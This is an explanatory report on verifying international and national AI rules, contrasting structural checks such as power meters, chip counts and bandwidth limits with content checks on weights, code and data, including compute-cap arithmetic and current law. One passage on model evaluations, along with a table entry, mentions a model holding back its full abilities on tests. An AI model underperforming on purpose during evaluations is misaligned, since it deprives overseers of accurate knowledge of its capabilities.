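# Structural and content-based verification of AI computations

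## The form and the content of a computation

Verifying AI computations means checking, from outside an organisation, whether the work its computers do follows an agreed rule. The rule may come from a treaty between rival states or a national law that binds AI companies. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, gives examples of what such rules might cover: the properties of a training run, the safety tests a developer carried out, the uses of a finished model, and the size and speed of the computing resources behind it. Most proposals begin with the computer chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that data and algorithms are easy to copy and share around the world, whereas hardware is physical and its owner can keep others from using it.

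Researchers call the two parties the prover and the verifier. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) define the prover as a state that claims to be trying to demonstrate its compliance with an agreement, and the verifier as the institution that assesses that compliance, which may be another state or an international body. The terms also fit a company and its regulator. A prover that runs a data centre is also its operator. Neither term implies good faith, and Harack and colleagues plan for a prover that wants to show compliance but will cheat wherever it can do so unnoticed.

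A verifier can look at the form of a computation (how many chips take part, how they connect, how much power they draw and when) or at its content (the code, the model, the data and the outputs).

### Training and inference

A workload is a job that runs on AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes workloads in general terms as taking in data, processing it and producing different data. In models like those behind chatbots, the processing is almost entirely multiplying and adding numbers. Some of those numbers come from the input. The rest, often many billions, are the model's weights, which hold what the model has learned.

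Training sets a model's weights through repeated iterations. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of examples through the model and measure the error, which is how far its outputs are from the desired ones. In the backward pass, they work back through the same calculation to find the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which a small change to each weight would change the error. An optimizer update then shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and the next iteration starts on new examples. Fine-tuning repeats these steps on an existing model to adjust its behaviour, usually with far less computing.

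Training a large model on one chip would take much too long, so developers divide the work among many. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes data parallelism, in which each chip or group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The chips exchange and average their gradients before each update so that the copies stay the same. *When Scaling Fails* (2026) notes that no chip can start the next iteration until all of them have finished the exchange, so the slowest chip limits the speed of the rest. In an example from *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, four seconds of computing are followed by one second of exchange, so communication takes up a fifth of the training time.

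This rhythm is visible in the cluster's power draw. Chips draw a lot of power while they compute and much less while they wait for gradients, and because they do both in step, the swings add up instead of cancelling. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings, large clusters may shed 80 to 95 per cent of their load within a fraction of a second, every few seconds. An ordinary cloud data centre runs many millions of small jobs that start at different moments, so its total draw changes slowly, over minutes or hours.

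Inference is the use of a finished model, and it needs only the forward pass. A chatbot handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two stages in handling a request. During prefill, the chips read the whole prompt and store intermediate results. During decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, using the stored results for each token. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy and draws more power, while in decode the chips spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory. Neither stage changes the weights, so there are no gradients to exchange, and each user's conversation is independent of the others. Scher and Thiergart estimate that efficient inference needs dozens to low hundreds of closely linked chips, whereas large-scale training uses thousands.

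### A chatbot cluster from outside and from inside

Suppose an operator has 4,000 chips in one building and declares that all of them serve a chatbot. An inspector who walks through the building can count the chips, identify their type and follow the cables to see which chips form a closely linked group. A meter on the supply line measures the power draw continuously. A counter on the network cables records the volume and timing of traffic without reading the bytes.

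If the declaration is true, the readings should show power use rising and falling with the users' waking hours, prompts arriving in small packets, and answers leaving as a slow stream of text. They should also show very little traffic between the groups of chips, because a long answer is only a few kilobytes, while the copies of a large model in training may have to reconcile hundreds of gigabytes at a single step. Satellite images provide less evidence. They show the rough scale of a data centre, as Harack and colleagues note, but knowing its scale and even its hardware is not enough to determine what the hardware is used for.

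An inspector walking through a computing cluster cannot see which model is running, what users ask it or what it answers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in a summary of the report by Harack and colleagues, says that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of tools. Suppose two clusters have the same chips and wiring and run models of the same size, but one serves the public and the other serves military planners. If the planners' prompts are about as long and as frequent as the public's, the clusters' power curves and traffic counts will match too. The clusters differ in their weights, prompts and answers, and only someone or something with access to those can tell them apart.

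The data also leave a gap, because a complete record of every conversation on 3,000 of the chips contains nothing about the other 1,000. To find out whether those chips were idle or training a new model, the verifier has to go back to counting chips and metering power, or demand a record for them as well.

### Structural checks and content checks

A structural check examines the form of a computation, meaning its size, timing, power draw, communication pattern or chip layout. A content check takes the code, weights, data or outputs as input, whether or not the verifier sees them.

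*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tests a structural check on a small scale. A probe on the power supply of one Nvidia H200, a data-centre AI chip, recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Using only the power draw, a classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Doing this for a hall full of chips is harder than for one chip measured at close range.

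Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a content check. Devices on every cable between the cluster and the outside world compute a hash of the passing traffic, a short string that serves as a commitment to the data without revealing them. An auditor can later select hashes and require the prover to send the corresponding data to a secure facility, which tests the data against the rule. This is a content check because the test takes the data as its input, even though the auditor need not read them.

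Neither name is standard, and the literature uses several others. The closest match is Scher and Thiergart's contrast between "high-level chip measures", such as power draw, bandwidth and core utilization, and methods that need "code access". "Code access" covers both an inspector who reads the code and a sealed test that reports one word about it, a difference that matters a good deal to the prover. O'Gara and colleagues use "workload classification" for telling AI work from other work, or one stage of a model's life from another, and "detailed workload verification" for establishing a property of the model or its training data, such as whether the data include material useful for building weapons. They expect detailed verification to work without direct access to code or data. They also list "compute accounting", signed measurements of how much computation took place, which is structural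 in the sense used here.

Harack and colleagues distinguish "blunt" from "fine-grained" mechanisms for stopping or slowing the creation of extremely large models. A blunt mechanism changes the chips or their physical arrangement so that a large model costs more to build, while a fine-grained one blocks the forbidden model without affecting other work. This distinction only partly overlaps with the one between structural and content-based verification. Blunt mechanisms need only structural evidence and fine-grained ones tend to need evidence about content, but the terms refer to how precisely a mechanism restricts computation, and a structural check can be quite precise about some things, such as the number of chips in a group.

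*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) groups verification methods by the equipment they use, which may be security features inside the chip, taps on the network between chips, or analog sensors such as power meters. It adds a group of methods that rely on people. This grouping does not follow the distinction between form and content, since a network tap can record form by counting bytes or content by copying them.

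### What a check reads, what the verifier learns, what the result establishes

Much of the confusion about these methods comes from treating three separate questions as one: what a check reads, what the verifier learns, and how strong the resulting evidence is. A check is structural or content-based depending on what it reads. What the verifier learns, called the disclosure, depends on who runs the check and how much of the result reaches the verifier. The evidence can be weak even when disclosure is total.

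Content can be read without being exposed, and reading form can do harm. Four possible checks on the chatbot's operator show this.

| | The verifier learns little | The verifier learns much |
|---|---|---|
| **Structural check** | Inspectors confirm a cap on the bandwidth that leaves each group of chips | The operator hands over the exact location of every chip it owns, military sites included |
| **Content check** | A neutral facility tests the weights and releases only "pass" or "fail" | An inspector reads the code, the weights and the users' conversations |

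The bandwidth cap is a version of what Harack and colleagues call a "fixed set" of chips. It makes a large training run harder but gives the verifier no other information about what the prover is doing. The list of locations is just as structural, but an army that regards its chips as weapons will refuse to supply it because an attacker could use it. Maps of the electricity grid raise the same objection. A power trace can also reveal more than its owner intends, depending on how finely the meter samples.

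On the content side, Scher and Thiergart describe a data centre that both parties trust, where a verifier repeats part of a declared workload and the data centre outputs only whether the declaration was correct. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, reports a smaller working demonstration. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic used private data that neither side revealed to the other, and ran code on it that both sides could inspect. At the opposite extreme, an inspector reads everything. This method discloses the most and needs the least new technology, which is why Scher and Thiergart treat access as a possible substitute for technical maturity.

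A power meter can establish that a cluster's power use follows a training-like schedule, but concluding that the cluster is training a model requires further evidence. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests three rules for distinguishing training from inference on modelled power traces. It includes five loads that resemble training but are not, and all five score as training. One of them, inference with requests arriving in regular waves (slightly under one wave per second), scores 1.00 under every rule. A training run whose chips are not synchronised scores 0.59 and 0.47 under two of the rules. If the chatbot's operator happened to release prompts to the chips in steady batches, the meter could therefore raise a false alarm even though its reading was accurate.

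Content checks have a similar weakness. If a facility tests the chatbot's weights and finds no dangerous knowledge, the result applies only to the weights it received, which may not be the ones that answer the public. Scher and Thiergart warn that even inspectors with access to the code may struggle to be confident that the chips actually run it. Baker and colleagues account for this in their framework by splitting verification into two tasks, showing that the declared uses of the chips comply and showing that there are no undeclared uses. The second task is harder because it requires proving an absence. Harack and colleagues observe that a state can show that it has a capability by using it, but that showing it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of various kinds.

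Verifying compliance with a rule also does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Baker and colleagues point out that even if a verifier proves that a model took fewer than some number of operations to train, a separate analysis is still needed to determine whether the limit addresses the danger that prompted it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection to structural evidence in particular, arguing that totals such as a model's training operations, or the split between training and inference, give little information about compliance with the rules its author has in mind. This objection is sound for rules about what a model contains or does, but not for rules about the totals themselves.

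### Transparency against security

A verifier would like to see everything, but a prover has reasons to show as little as possible, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make the prover less safe. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. The tradeoff predates AI. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security apparatus to attack his regime. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, and one main reason is that effective inspection would have meant gathering information on civilian biotechnology companies, possibly including their trade secrets.

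An AI developer's most sensitive information is its weights and code. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without paying to train it, and can learn from the code how to build the next one. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures this information could be as closely held as the location of nuclear weapons. Companies worry about competitors and states worry about attackers, but Harack adds that verifiers have secrets too. A test for knowledge of biological weapons may have to contain some of that knowledge. A prover that knows the questions in advance can also prepare a model that passes the test but breaks the spirit of the rule.

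How sharp the conflict is depends on how sensitive the information is, how much irrelevant material comes along with the relevant fact, and what the other side's intelligence services already know. Harack and colleagues judge that a human inspector in a data centre would notice little beyond the layout, hardware and connections they came to see, provided that the state has not put the chips next to secret military equipment. However, there are millions of AI chips, too many for human inspectors to keep re-inspecting.

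Content might be verified with computations that release only a conclusion, such as zero-knowledge proofs, which mathematically establish a statement about hidden data. Confidential computing, a chip feature with a similar purpose, shields code and data from the chip's operator and lets a remote party confirm which code is running. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group, suggests in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this feature makes the choice between verifiability and privacy "perhaps a false dichotomy". That may hold for commercial models, for which Harack judges today's confidential computing probably good enough. But its designers did not build it to withstand attacks by a great power, and he would not rely on it to keep state secrets from the United States or China.

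## Deciding whether a rule needs a structural or a content check

Before choosing an instrument, someone drafting a rule about AI needs to know whether structural evidence could ever establish whether a prover complies. If it could, demanding content would expose the prover's secrets for no benefit. If compliance depends on the content of the computation, no meter can establish it, however accurate.

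### The same-form test

A structural check alone cannot verify a rule if two computations with the same form could differ in whether they comply. Two computations have the same form if they use the same number of chips with the same wiring, draw the same power at the same moments and exchange the same amounts of data. Because a structural check takes only form as its input, it must give both computations the same result, which will be wrong for one of them. Better meters do not help, because there is no difference in form to measure.

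Scher and Thiergart expect measures such as power draw and network traffic to look very similar whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity. The chips multiply the input by the same weights whatever the words mean. A longer prompt takes more arithmetic, but 500 tokens about football take about as much as 500 tokens about breaking into a bank's servers. A rule against helping with cyberattacks therefore needs a content check.

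Scher and Thiergart present the resemblance between computations on different topics as an advantage. Inspectors could read the code and inputs while the model handles harmless questions, record the signature of that work, and then rely on the signature alone when the model processes national security material. The same resemblance keeps the prover's prompts secret and prevents the verifier from learning their subject. The resemblance is expected rather than measured, and answers on one topic might in practice run longer than answers on another. A prover who wanted to hide the topic could even out such differences by padding.

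Cloud companies are in a similar position with their customers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines the data these companies already hold. From billing records and routine measurements, they can probably identify the type of workload a customer runs, and they can estimate how much computing it used. They would currently have to look at the customer's code or data to find out which training data the customer used or whether the customer ran a particular safety evaluation.

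A rule that passes the test may still be hard to verify, because two forms can differ by less than the instruments can detect, and a prover can deliberately change the form of its work. Scher and Thiergart imagine training that uses 40 per cent of the chips' capacity on average and inference that uses 20 per cent. A prover could slow its training to match the inference figure, which would double either the time or the number of chips it needed. A company might not accept the delay or the extra chips, but a state determined to cheat might. The designer should therefore also consider every disguise the prover has the resources to use.

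Structural evidence can also help with a rule that fails the test. Suppose a treaty bans training on data about nerve agents. A power meter cannot identify the subject of a training run, but if it shows that a building's chips had no power all month, those chips did no training that month. In general, structural evidence can clear a site that lacks the means to break the rule, but it cannot distinguish permitted from forbidden work at a site that has them.

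For some rules, even a content check is not enough. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find weaknesses in software may be proper from a well-meaning security tester but misuse from a criminal. The prompt and the answer can be identical in both cases, so the verifier needs to know who is asking, which it can't learn by checking the computation.

### Ten rules

The table applies the test to ten rules, most of them adapted from the possible agreements that Harack and colleagues discuss.

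| Rule | Can two computations with the same form differ in compliance? | What the verifier must observe | Best structural proxy | What the proxy misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | Yes, if one run continues an earlier one | All operations that went into a model over its history | Chips × time × rate of work | Earlier training; how the total divides among models |
| Ban on large training runs | Seldom | Whether many chips are training one model together | Size of linked groups; rhythm of power and traffic | Runs spread over small sites or slowed to resemble inference |
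| Inference-only sites | Yes, if the output feeds training elsewhere | Whether weights change and where the output goes | Low traffic between groups of chips | Small fine-tuning jobs; text generated for training |
| Limit on cluster size | No | The number of chips and the links between them | The count itself | Hidden chips and hidden links |
| Approved models only | Yes | The identity of the weights in use | The signature of an approved model | A fine-tuned copy of the same size |
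| Banned training data | Yes | The training data | Whether any training took place | The subject of the data |
| Banned training methods | Often | The training code and settings | The sequence of phases in a run | What the training rewards |
| Limits on topics of use | Yes | Prompts and answers | Volume of text | The subject of the text |
| Cap on compute per user | Yes | Operations per request and the person behind it | Chip time per account | One person with several accounts |
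| Authentic model evaluations | Yes | The tested weights, the test and the score | Chip time set aside for the test | A substituted model, or one that underperforms on purpose |

A structural check is fully sufficient only for the limit on cluster size, because that rule is itself about structure. An inspector who has counted every chip and traced every cable has observed everything the rule covers. The remaining risk is that some chips are in a building the inspector does not know about.

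A verifier may need little content to check a rule that only models with approved training may run. Fine-tuning changes the values of a model's weights but usually not their number or arrangement. The chips perform the same multiplications before and after, so a power signature cannot reveal the change. However, the verifier does not have to see the weights themselves. Harack and colleagues suggest that the prover could declare a fingerprint of the model and the identifiers of the chips it will run on, which might be enough for this rule.

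Rules on data and methods need a content check. Harack and colleagues mention a possible ban on reinforcement learning methods that can produce agents able to plan over long periods. A developer could run the same training program on short puzzles or on simulated projects that last for months, and the chips' activity might look the same in both cases. Whether a rule on data can be verified also depends on how strict it is. Baker and colleagues describe methods for verifying work that occupies thousands of chips for months. They include a rule on 90 per cent of a leading model's training data, but do not promise to verify a rule on all of it, because a developer could add forbidden data in a run too small for their methods to cover.

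An honest evaluation and a rigged one may ask models of the same size the same number of questions, and therefore look identical from outside. Scher and Thiergart see protecting both sides' secrets and confirming that the tested model is the one in use as fairly narrow technical problems. Making the test measure what it is supposed to is a long-term scientific task, because a developer, or the model itself, may hold back the model's full abilities.

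Enforcing a cap on compute per user requires measuring compute, which is a structural quantity, and knowing which accounts belong to the same person. Ten accounts that each stay under the cap may comply with the rule, unless they all belong to one person and exceed it together. Heim and colleagues think cloud companies could verify the identity of the few customers who rent the most computing, perhaps with the kind of intelligence reports that banks commission on risky clients. Verifying identities would be much harder for a chatbot company with millions of users.

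A designer who cannot obtain content could rewrite the rule so that it passes the test. For example, a treaty could limit the bandwidth between groups of chips, one of the blunt mechanisms described earlier, instead of banning a dangerous kind of model. But the limit would also hamper work that nobody wanted to restrict, and Harack and colleagues think blunt mechanisms probably cannot achieve a true ban.

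### Working out a compute cap

A compute cap limits the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It looks like a purely structural rule, but the calculation shows where content comes in. Take a model with 70 billion parameters (for this purpose, weights) and a training set of 15 trillion tokens. The usual estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six comes from the passes that the earlier account of training described. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes two operations. The backward pass takes about four, because the chips have to work out how the error depends on each layer's inputs and also how it depends on each layer's weights. Each of these calculations costs about as much as the forward pass. For the example model:

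6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The other estimate starts from the hardware. Suppose the developer uses 16,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly that of Nvidia's H100 in the 16-bit number format common in training. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, so assume that they achieve 40 per cent of the peak, a fraction known as utilisation:

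16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

At that rate the cluster reaches 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations in about 984,000 seconds, or 11.4 days.

The estimates agree here only because the time in the example was chosen to make them match. In a real check, they would come from different kinds of evidence. The numbers of parameters and tokens are facts about content, which the prover has to declare and a power meter cannot measure. The numbers of chips and days are facts about structure. A verifier with only the hardware figures can estimate how much work the cluster did, but not which model the work was for.

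Figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in 2024, suggest that 40 per cent is a sensible assumption. Its training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 H100s, according to *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026). Scher and Thiergart use a rate of 16 million tokens every 6.2 seconds in their calculations for the same model. Under the formula, that rate equals about 6.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 38 per cent of the cluster's peak. At that speed, the run would take about 70 days.

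#### Errors in the estimate from the model

The formula leaves out some work, such as comparing each token with the others in a long text. It can also overstate the number of operations when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token. Entering the full trillion would give a count about thirty times too high.

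Chips may also do more work than the formula requires, because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a developer declares 10²⁵ operations but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The declaration is true if the rule counts only the operations that the training mathematically requires, but false if it counts every operation the chips performed, so a treaty would have to specify which ones count.

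#### Errors in the estimate from the hardware

Utilisation is the largest uncertainty. If the verifier knows only that 16,000 chips were busy for 11.4 days, the safe assumption is that they ran at their peak throughout, which gives a ceiling of about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the true figure. The developer in the example has complied with a cap of 10²⁵, but this ceiling is too high to prove it. To clear the developer, the verifier would have to establish that average utilisation stayed below about 64 per cent. Heim and colleagues suggest estimating utilisation from counters inside the chips or measurements of power, but they caution that power does not rise in proportion to the work done.

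The ceiling also depends on the assumed peak speed of the chip. An H100 can work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the ceiling doubles if the developer might have used the smaller format. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation, which implies a peak of about 6.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. With a peak of 10¹⁵, about 38,000 chips would be enough.

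#### Which model received the operations

Even a perfect count of operations doesn't show how they were used. Heim and colleagues describe a cluster that could spend the same total on one large training run, on several small ones or on serving finished models, so the total is only an upper limit for any single job. A customer could also split a model's training between two cloud companies so that neither sees enough operations to report. Heim and colleagues therefore recommend recording the rate of operations as well as the total, since a very high rate can show that a customer is working on a reportable scale before the total reaches the threshold.

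A compute cap fails the same-form test because of continued training. Suppose two clusters each perform 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the same way, but one starts from random weights and the other from a model that has already received 8 × 10²⁴. If the cap over a model's lifetime is 10²⁵, the new model complies, but the continued one exceeds it with a total of 1.3 × 10²⁵. Harack and colleagues mention a possible remedy, which is to require a developer who declares a new model to name a verifiable source of randomness, so that the verifier could compare an early copy of the weights against it. This is a narrow content check. Alternatively, the prover could show that all its chips together could not have reached the cap, which requires compute accounting across every site.

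### Compute totals in current law

The European Union's AI Act classifies models by total compute, using two thresholds that Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains. Above 10²³ operations, a model with general uses counts as a general-purpose model, and its provider must document it and respect copyright. At 10²⁵, the Act treats the model as a possible systemic risk, and the provider must also assess risks, test for dangerous capabilities, secure the model and report serious incidents. The 70-billion-parameter example would fall between the two thresholds, and Llama 3.1 405B is above both. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines allow providers to estimate the total from the hardware or from the model's architecture, using essentially the same two formulas as above.

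*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or 15 million euros. The Commission's AI Office also has a panel of 60 independent experts and a channel for whistleblowers, according to the Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Other parts of the Act will not take full effect until 2028, according to the updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). But Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments that caused much of the delay did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models.

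A 2023 US executive order required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in 2025. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number of operations, and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold. California's law counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so a regulator would need the model's history, not just the size of one run.

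In all these laws, exceeding the threshold is legal but triggers duties. These mostly concern content, such as testing the model or explaining how the developer manages its risks. A developer near the threshold may have a reason to choose a low estimate, but unlike a state breaking a treaty that forbids the run, it does not have to hide the whole run.

None of these laws requires a technical check of the total. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reported in June 2026 that enforcement of the European threshold relied on developers' own reports, as the American order had, and that no technical means of verifying claims about training existed. The Commission can evaluate a model, but it cannot tell from the model's answers how many operations were used to train it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues described an international agreement on frontier AI as a future possibility, and estimated that a deployable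 proof of concept for their own method would take about 36 months. On that evidence, no government had adopted technical verification of training by mid-2026, though any private talks between governments would not appear in it.

### Reinforcement learning as a borderline case

Reinforcement learning combines training and inference, which a ban on training at certain sites treats as separate activities. The model generates many attempts at a task, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing code. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Physically, generating the attempts is inference, with no gradients to exchange.

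Generating attempts can take up most of the computation. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model generates 10 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer keeps a tenth of them for updating the weights. Generation needs only the forward pass, at two operations per parameter per token, or 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations in total. Training on the remaining trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, takes 4.2 × 10²³. Generation therefore accounts for roughly 77 per cent of the arithmetic. It also tends to use chips less efficiently. With Scher and Thiergart's illustrative figures of 20 per cent utilisation for inference and 40 per cent for training, it would occupy 87 per cent of the chip time. If the developer trained on every attempt, generation would be only a quarter of the arithmetic, so its share depends heavily on the method.

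The developer can also put the two kinds of work in different buildings. One site generates attempts and sends out the text, while a smaller one updates the weights and periodically sends back a new copy, which for this model is about 140 gigabytes in a 16-bit format. Frequent transfers of that size would be a structural clue, since a chatbot does not normally need new weights every hour. But if the method tolerates slightly outdated weights, the transfers can be as rare as ordinary product updates, and the meter readings at the generating site will look like those of a site that only serves a model.

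Even reading the output text may not show whether it was generated for training. A coding assistant's answers to customers could be identical to a model's practice attempts at programming problems, but the practice attempts are then used to update a model's weights. A rule that limits a site to inference therefore has to state whether generating training material counts as training. If it does, the verifier has to trace how the output is used next.

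Scher and Thiergart raised a broader form of this problem in 2024, when they warned that generating synthetic training data might one day account for most of the cost of training. In 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues still considered pre-training, the first long run on a large body of data, to be the largest single part of training compute. But they also described reinforcement learning as increasingly important to what leading models can do, and their proposed method does not yet cover it.

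### Compute as a weakening proxy for capability

Governments cap or count training compute because larger runs have tended to produce more capable models. But developers keep finding better methods, and Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year as a result. In their example, a model that needed 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024. A cap fixed at 10²⁵ operations therefore permits more capable models every year, even if every developer obeys it.

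Training totals also leave out what happens after training. Some models give better answers when they use more computing power on each question, and Harack and colleagues list limits on such use as a separate kind of rule. A developer can also fine-tune a model for a dangerous task while adding very little to its training total. Scher and Thiergart think the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a sufficient proxy for danger.

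However, better methods are often available to everyone, and a developer with more chips can use them in a larger training run. Regulators may therefore still be able to use compute to identify the developers most likely to have the leading models, even as it becomes less useful for judging what any particular model can do. This is a reason to prefer thresholds that determine which developers must be examined more closely, as in European law, over a fixed cap meant to prevent a capability from being developed.

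A treaty could lower its cap each year to keep pace, but that would make verification harder. If efficiency triples annually, a cap of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two years. The example cluster of 16,000 chips could reach that in two days. Over 90 days it performs about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so a 5 per cent error in the verifier's measurements would be 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a quarter of the original cap but enough for two runs that break the lowered one.

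## Limiting what a cluster can do through its wiring

Measuring how much work a cluster did leaves wide margins of error, as the compute cap showed. If the prover arranges its hardware so that the forbidden work would be very slow, the verifier can inspect the arrangement instead of doing much of the measuring. For a ban on large training runs, the usual proposal is an interconnect bandwidth limit. The prover divides its chips into groups, often called pods, with fast links inside each group and only a slow link to everything outside it. The slow link can carry the text that users send and receive, but not the gradients the groups would have to exchange to train one model together.

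*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues for a "fixed set" of chips, in which the manufacturer builds the restriction into the chips. Scher and Thiergart move the restriction into the network equipment, which also works for chips already in use but requires inspectors to enter the data centre. O'Gara and colleagues describe a looser version that sets an adjustable cap on the number of linked chips or on their total bandwidth, without fixing in advance which chips belong together.

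Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 H100s. Meta used groups of that size for most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, with each group working on its own share of the data. About ten chips have enough memory to run some of the best models of 2024, but larger groups, perhaps up to about 128 chips, answer requests more efficiently.

### Installing and inspecting the limit

Inspectors begin by counting the chips and opening the servers to look for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. Engineers then regroup the chips and route each group's outside traffic through a single interface that limits its speed. Scher and Thiergart imagine a physical switch with two positions, for example 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) and 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), which an inspector or a camera can read. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief from Lucid Computing,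 which is developing such a system, suggests that two rival states could each build a limiter and install the two in series. The slower limiter would set the speed, so each state would have to trust only its own.

The prover could undo all this by plugging in a faster cable. Harack and colleagues therefore call for comprehensive monitoring of the wiring after it is installed. Scher and Thiergart propose cameras, random inspections and checks on the supply of cables, in case someone sells a fast cable as a slow one. They also worry about hidden radios, because a 500 Mb/s link, roughly the speed of a 5G phone, could be enough to let a group join a training run. They suggest enclosing each group in a Faraday cage, a metal shell that blocks radio signals.

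The limit also slows down a lawful operator who needs to load a model. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes (GB) in a 16-bit format, and loading them at 1 Mb/s would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest opening the fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. If it opened in both directions, the groups could use it to exchange a full set of gradients. Loading a model requires only incoming traffic, so the limit on outgoing traffic can stay in place.

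A cheaper variant counts the traffic and raises an alarm when there is too much. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype, the prover runs the verifier's monitoring program on its own machines and attests that the program covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. Unlike a physically slow link, this check depends on a report from the prover.

Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that a bandwidth limit would take less than two years to develop. The Alignment Forum essay *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that governments could securely install limiters as slow as 100 kilobits per second with one year of lead time. But if a group of 128 chips shared that limit, only about 3,000 tokens could pass each second at four bytes per token, far fewer than the chips can handle.

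### The arithmetic of tokens and gradients

Suppose that a group of chips generates 100,000 tokens of text per second, which is Lucid Computing's estimate for a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips. The estimate comes from an AI-generated appendix, but it will do as a round number. At four bytes per token, the output is:

100,000 × 4 bytes = 0.4 megabytes per second (MB/s)

This fits through a link of 1 MB/s with room to spare. (A byte is eight bits, so 1 MB/s is eight times as fast as 1 Mb/s.)

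Now suppose that the operator secretly uses many such groups to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the compute cap example. With data parallelism, each group has to send out its gradients and receive the average after every iteration. There is one gradient for each parameter, and in a 16-bit format each takes up two bytes:

70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 GB

140 GB ÷ 1 MB/s = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours

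If the link can carry 1 MB/s in each direction at once, an exchange takes about 39 hours. With batches of 16 million tokens, the run needs about 940,000 iterations to process its 15 trillion tokens. The cluster of 16,000 chips would finish in 11.4 days with fast links, but would need more than 4,000 years with 1 MB/s links.

The exchange time is proportional to the size of the model and inversely proportional to the speed of the link. At 1 MB/s, an exchange takes 4.4 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 9.4 days for one with 405 billion. The slowdown is no greater for larger models, however, because on a given cluster with a given batch size, the computing time for each iteration also grows in proportion to the number of parameters. It rises from about one second for the 70-billion-parameter model to about six for the 405-billion-parameter one, so the 1 MB/s limit makes both runs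 about 130,000 times slower.

Doubling the number of chips in a group doubles the text it produces, so its link must be twice as fast. Its gradients stay the same size, so a forbidden exchange of gradients over that link takes half as long. A larger group can also do more training without using the link.

### Scher and Thiergart's calculation

Scher and Thiergart compare the traffic from training and inference using figures for Llama 3.1 405B. In ordinary training, each group of 128 chips would have to send about 810 GB every 6.2 seconds, or 131 GB per second. For inference, they use the traffic from reading prompts, which is heavier than the traffic from writing answers. Published tests showed 16 chips reading about 5,000 tokens per second, which suggests 40,000 for a group of 128. At 17 bits per token, enough to identify one entry in a vocabulary of 128,000, this comes to 85 kilobytes per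 second. Training traffic is about 1.5 million times greater.

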